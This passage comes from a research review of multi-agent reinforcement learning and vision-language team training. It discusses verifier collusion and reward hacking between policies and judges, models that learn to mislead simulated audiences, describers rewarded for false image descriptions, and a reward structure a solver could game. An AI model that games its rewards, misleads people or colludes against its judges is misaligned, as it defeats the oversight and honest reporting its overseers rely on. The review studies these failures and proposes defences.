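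Zhang calls this verifier collusion, though neither model has to aim at cooperation. Wang and colleagues also hypothesize that mutual adaptation between policy and evaluator contributes to reward hacking in general. Experiments support parts of the process. In the Generative RLHF-V case, GPT-4o gave high marks to the same self-praise that the trained reward model had encouraged, so two different evaluators shared a weakness. But none of the studies described here measured the full sequence, from shared mistakes to a reward that carries no information.

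The usual protection is to tie the judge to something that training cannot change. *RL Tango* uses known answers. Zhang also describes CriticLean, which trains a critic with help from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. This check does not depend on any model's judgment, but it does not show whether the formal statement matches the intended question.

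For tasks without such checks, developers can use human annotations. *VeriFine* (2026), which trains models to reason about physical environments, keeps a second judge that compares answers with high-quality human annotations. If the ordinary judge's rewards keep rising while the second judge finds no improvement, the system refines the ordinary judge using uncertain and inconsistent judgements of the newest policy's outputs. It deliberately includes failures in this data, which may help avoid the blindness that *Keep or Roll Back?* found after retraining without them.

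### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the judges were simulated customers, voters and social media users. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each item, GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personas, who each chose between two messages.

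El and Zou then fine-tuned the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's written reasons. The method used no separate reward model or human preferences, and the audience did not learn. GPT-4o compared the finished messages with their sources and flagged several kinds of harmful content.

The table shows results for the version that also learned from written reasons. The win rate is against the untrained model, so 50 per cent means no improvement. The other columns give the percentage of messages flagged before and after training.

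| Task and content | Qwen win rate | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama win rate | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: unsupported figures | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 54.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: unsupported figures | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
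| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 52.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media went from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, or about 32 more posts in a test of 1,024. This is the 188.6 per cent rise that is the paper's most striking figure. In one example, a trained model changed a reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80. In another, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material.

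The link between winning and misleading is less consistent than the title suggests. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose, but it won hardly any more customers, while Llama gained followers and used fewer unsupported figures. The abstract's figures for sales and elections pair gains with harms from different models or training methods, which makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was.

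### What can simulated audiences tell us?

The experiment does support the limited conclusion that training on the choices of an audience that sees only the messages can make some misleading content more common, even when the instructions forbid it. The audience had no product description or article to check against, so an invented detail could only help a message win approval. Showing the audience the source would test this explanation, much as Fact-RLHF gave its reward model image captions.

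The size of the effect is uncertain. El and Zou defined disinformation as any number or quantitative claim not explicitly in the source, so a correct calculation could count. They checked GPT-4o's flags by hand on 20 messages for each kind of content. That is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, which would exceed several of the rates in the table. The comparison between before and after training is more reliable than the rates themselves, because they used the same check for both.

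A second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, gave mixed results. On average across models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0 per cent and populist language by 19.3 per cent in relative terms, while unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent. Unsupported figures in election messages did not change on average. The effect evidently depends partly on the simulated audience, which in the main experiment included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

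El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. The 38 participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, close to its 55.9 per cent win rate in simulation. This suggests that the gain in appeal carries over to people, but the test did not measure whether they noticed false claims or would keep buying from a seller who made them. Real customers can also return a product or read reviews. The simulation would be more realistic for a market where AI agents do the buying.

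The training pairs came from the same model, and no rival changed its strategy in response, so the study measured the effect of selecting popular messages. It did not test the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn of, in which competitors push one another towards more deception.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together, for example when one agent's program calls a helper function that another agent has changed. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that harms others, as when sellers together keep prices high.

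Conflict within a team and collusion against the judge need different remedies, because a shared reward can reduce conflict but also encourage collusion. If one agent writes a misleading report that the judge would believe but a checking agent could expose, both agents earn more when the checker stays silent. Rewarding the checker separately for finding real errors would remove that incentive, if something outside the team can confirm them.

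Researchers also worry that capable agents could coordinate without their overseers noticing. The experiments described here found judges that weakened, a verifier that collapsed and messages that misled, but no team that learned to collude against its judge.

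## What is known about training teams of agents that also process images?

Only a few studies have trained more than one role on tasks with images. Most use models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and rewards based on known answers. None trains a whole team on human preferences.

In a team, an agent that cannot see the image has to rely on another agent's description of it, and a reward for the final answer does not measure whether that description is accurate.

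### Right answers from wrong descriptions

Suppose a describer sees a bar chart with a blue bar at 40 and a red bar at 35. An answerer, which sees only the describer's text, has to say whether the blue bar is taller. The describer writes four descriptions, and the answerer replies to each.

| Description | Answer | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 40, red 35 | Yes | 1 | +1 |
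| Blue 80, red 20 | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| Blue 35, red 40 | No | 0 | −1 |
| Blue 30, red 45 | No | 0 | −1 |

The second description gets both values wrong, but training reinforces it as strongly as the accurate one. The answerer cannot detect the mistake and earns a reward for relying on the wrong description. A question about the total would expose the error, because the answer would be 100 instead of 75. Yes-or-no questions give little protection against such errors, so varying the questions helps somewhat.

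A single model can also reach a right answer from a misread chart, but it still has access to the image while it reasons. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025) found that when one agent in a team passes on a visual error as text, later agents amplify it. Its remedy is to pass some of the image tokens along with the text.

Other researchers have changed how they score descriptions. *CapRL* (2025) has a text-only model answer several multiple-choice questions from each description, because a single answer is not a robust score. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) hides the question from the model that writes the description, so that it cannot include the answer.

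### Training a describer and an answerer together

Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, trained both roles at the same time, using one model with two sets of instructions. Their method, PRCO, works as follows:

1. The describer sees the image and the question, and writes four descriptions.
2. The answerer writes eight answers from each description.
3. Each description earns the share of its eight answers that match the known answer. It earns nothing if a separate model finds that it gives the answer away.
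4. The answerer earns a reward for correct answers and a smaller one for the right format.

Averaging over eight answers reduces the effect of chance, but it would not help in the chart example, where the false description leads to the right answer every time.

The answerer works without the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps, then sees both the image and the description. The researchers added this warm-up because an answerer that gets the image too early tends to ignore the description. Descriptions then earn similar rewards whatever their quality, so the describer has little to learn from.

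The table shows average accuracy in per cent on eight visual reasoning benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 42.5 |
| Single model, GRPO | 45.5 |
| Single model, DAPO | 47.4 |
| PRCO | 49.6 |
| PRCO without the check for leaked answers | 48.7 |
| PRCO with a frozen model scoring the descriptions | 48.2 |
| PRCO without updates from the descriptions | 48.2 |
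| PRCO with an answerer that never sees the image | 47.7 |
| PRCO without the warm-up | 47.2 |

Without the warm-up, the two roles did slightly worse than a single model trained with DAPO. Training the describer to help a frozen answerer worked no better than leaving its descriptions out of the updates. This suggests the two roles gained from adapting to each other, although the differences are small and the paper gives one result per version.

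PRCO also seems to have improved image reading. It reduced perception errors, as classified by GPT-5.1, by 39.2 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 7.6 per cent for GRPO. The researchers report no collapse in training.

Miao and colleagues tested the description reward by having GPT-5.5 rate 800 descriptions for informativeness and accuracy. The reward and GPT-5.5 ranked descriptions of the same image in the same order in 73.5 per cent of pairs. Some of the disagreements may be GPT-5.5's mistakes. The test also did not count how many false descriptions had earned a full reward, which is the figure needed for cases like the chart example.

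### Letting the second agent check the image

A second agent that sees the image can catch some of these errors. In *MRC-MMAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a solver answers questions about images using web search and a zoom tool. An inspector then reviews the image, the search results and the proposed answer, without access to the correct answer. It either accepts the proposed answer or sends it back for one more attempt. The roles share one set of weights, train at the same time and receive the same advantage.

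The reward gives 0.7 for a correct final answer, 0.1 for valid format and up to 0.2 for the inspector's decision and its result. For a run with valid format, the totals are:

| First answer | Inspector's decision | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Right | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Send back | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Send back | Right | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Send back | Wrong | 0.2 |
| Right | Send back | Wrong | 0.1 |
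| Wrong | Accept | Wrong | 0.1 |

If the inspector sends every answer back, the solver earns more by starting with a wrong answer and correcting it than by being right both times. This reward hack was possible, since an untrained inspector sent back 98.3 per cent of answers. However, training both roles raised the accuracy of first answers from 18.4 to 57.2 per cent, so there is no sign that the solver learned to start with wrong answers.

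The 7-billion-parameter version scored 64.0 per cent on FVQA, a test of factual questions about images, compared with 58.3 for a single solver trained with GRPO and the same token and tool limits. Training the solver first and adding the inspector in a second stage gave 59.1, which favours training the roles together. Most of the gain came from the solver, since the team still scored 62.2 when only the solver's text counted in training.

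The inspector's accuracy is harder to judge because the figures conflict. The trained inspector accepted 39.6 per cent of first answers, although 57.2 per cent were right, so it must have sent back a right answer in at least 17.6 per cent of runs. The published error rate is 5.3 per cent. The researchers report no collapse of the full system, but they found that when a single agent reviewed its own work within its reasoning, the reviewing tended to degrade during training.

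### Medical teams trained in turn

*MMedAgent-RL* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models its team of agents on a hospital visit. A triage agent chooses a medical specialty, three specialist agents give opinions, and an attending agent uses the image and their opinions to choose an answer. The researchers used GRPO to train the triage agent and then the attending agent, both starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The specialists were frozen proprietary models.

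Each trained agent had its own verifiable reward. The triage agent earned its reward for matching the image to the right specialty, such as a tissue slide to a pathologist, regardless of the final diagnosis. This avoids dividing credit among the agents, but the triage agent can't learn which specialists actually help.

The attending agent trained first on cases where all the specialists were right, then on cases where only some were, and finally on cases where all were wrong. On the medical questions in MMMU, which were not used in training, the full team scored 71.9 per cent, compared with 54.2 without specialists and 50.2 without the attending agent's reinforcement learning. The original model scored 56.6 on its own, so the specialists' advice seems to have hurt performance until the attending agent learned how to use it. The paper's headline gain of 23.6 per cent is relative to supervised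 fine-tuning.

The order of training could also teach the agent to contradict the specialists without looking at the image, because in the last stage doing so is always right on a yes-or-no question. Accuracy still rose during this stage on three of the four tests in the ablation, so the agent had not simply learned to disagree. The main results include no reports of instability or reward hacking.

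### Games and self-made questions

In *Vision-Zero*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play every role in a game. Four "civilians" see a picture and a "spy" sees a blank one. Each player gives two clues about the picture, and the civilians then vote on who the spy is. Training switches between the clues and the votes depending on how easily the civilians find the spy.

A correct vote earns 1 point, a wrong vote loses 1, and "don't know" loses 0.5. This reward is verifiable because the game records who the spy is. The clue reward depends on the other players' votes. The spy loses points when it attracts more votes than the average civilian, and the civilians gain the same total. Unlike the chart example, the game has a check on false clues, because the voters have the same picture. A civilian who gives a false clue can attract their suspicion, and each vote against a civilian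 lowers its reward.

Across six reasoning benchmarks, the published scores average 41.1 per cent before training and 44.3 to 44.5 after, depending on the type of picture used in the games. Training on clues alone levelled off early, which the researchers attribute to votes being a poor reward while the voters cannot tell the spy from the civilians. On LogicVista, alternating between clue and vote training scored 2 points higher than clue training alone, but only 1 point, or about five questions, higher than vote training alone. Competition between the roles may therefore have added little beyond the verifiable reward.

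Other systems have a question-writer and a solver learn from unlabelled images. *EvoLMM* (2025) rewards the solver when its answers agree. If the solver counts three oysters in four attempts and five in a fifth, the answer "three" gets a higher reward even if there are five oysters. EvoLMM scales the reward with the degree of agreement, partly to avoid leaving the question-writer with no reward. *VisPlay* (2025) also improves a question-writer and a solver over repeated rounds, and *iReasoner* (2026) describes its training as alternating between the two.

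*DUEL* (2026) warns that rewarding agreement can reinforce confident mistakes and then stop helping. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that such rewards can become less accurate during training. In its method, a model writes several descriptions of each image, a visual checker tests every claim, and the model is trained on the descriptions that do best in these checks. Templates then turn the trained model's descriptions into questions and computed answers for the solver. In the chart example, the checker would catch the false bar heights if it read the chart correctly.

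### Teams that operate screens and robots

Systems that operate a phone or computer often use one agent to plan the next step and another to find the right place on the screen. *SWIRL* (2025) trains two such agents in turn with GRPO, freezing one while updating the other. *Co-EPG* (2025) uses GRPO to train planning and locating models over repeated rounds, and reports stable improvement. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026) addresses models that produce physical actions, such as a robot's movements. Its agents share one reward, and it draws on a formula that splits the team's advantage among them.

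### Training one agent and freezing the other

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-V*, trained only a critic, which reads another model's answer and points out mistakes for it to correct. GPT-4o inserted one to five false details into correct answers, and three vision-language models wrote critiques. The score for a critique combined GPT-4o's rating with the overlap

errors correctly found / (errors inserted + errors claimed − errors correctly found)

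A critique that claims four errors and finds two of the three inserted ones scores 2 / (3 + 4 − 2) = 0.4. The formula penalises false alarms, which the researchers expected longer critiques to produce. They ranked the critiques by score and used the rankings as preferences to train the critic with DPO. The preferences therefore came from models and a rule, not from people.

With the critic's feedback, the frozen Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 61.4 to 73.2 per cent on MathVista, a visual mathematics test, but fell from 60.7 to 56.2 per cent on MMStar, a general visual test. The other two models tested improved on all eight benchmarks. Because the answering model stays frozen, it cannot be trained to ignore unhelpful criticisms.

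According to *Insight-V++* (2026), the Insight-V pipeline trains a reasoning agent and a summarising agent with supervised learning, then applies DPO to the reasoning agent alone.

Kimi K2.5 both reads images and directs frozen subagents, so it could show how these problems appear at a much larger scale. Kimi Team tested the swarm on three benchmarks that cover web research, file downloading, long documents and long-form writing, but none of them measures image reading, and the image scores are for the model without the swarm. On the company's own benchmark, the swarm scored 58.3 per cent and a single agent scored 41.6 per cent. The K2.6 figures described earlier give the swarm's size but not its accuracy on images.

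### Predictions for teams with images

Some predictions about these teams are based on separate results from single vision-language models and text-only teams. For example, a team's score could rise while its describer gets no better at reading images, because a single model can improve at geometry without usable pictures. PRCO's results are compatible with this, since it kept 5.7 of its 7.2 points of improvement without any updates from the descriptions.

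Unclear images could also destabilise training. If a team asks its describer to look again whenever an image is hard to read, the describer will act more often in failed runs. A shared baseline would then enlarge the describer's updates, as it did for the search agent in Dr. MAS. Recording each agent's gradient norm with shared and separate baselines would test this.

The chart example also leads to the prediction that false descriptions will persist or spread when the answerer cannot see the image. An experiment could test this with charts drawn by a program, so that another program could check every number in a description. It would compare four teams, with the describer either trained or frozen and the answerer either seeing the chart or not. At several points in training, the researchers would measure what share of right answers followed a false description. If the prediction is right,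 this share will be highest, and fall least, in the team with a trained describer and an answerer that cannot see the chart. Repeating the runs with questions that require exact values would show whether such questions are enough to keep false descriptions from persisting or spreading.
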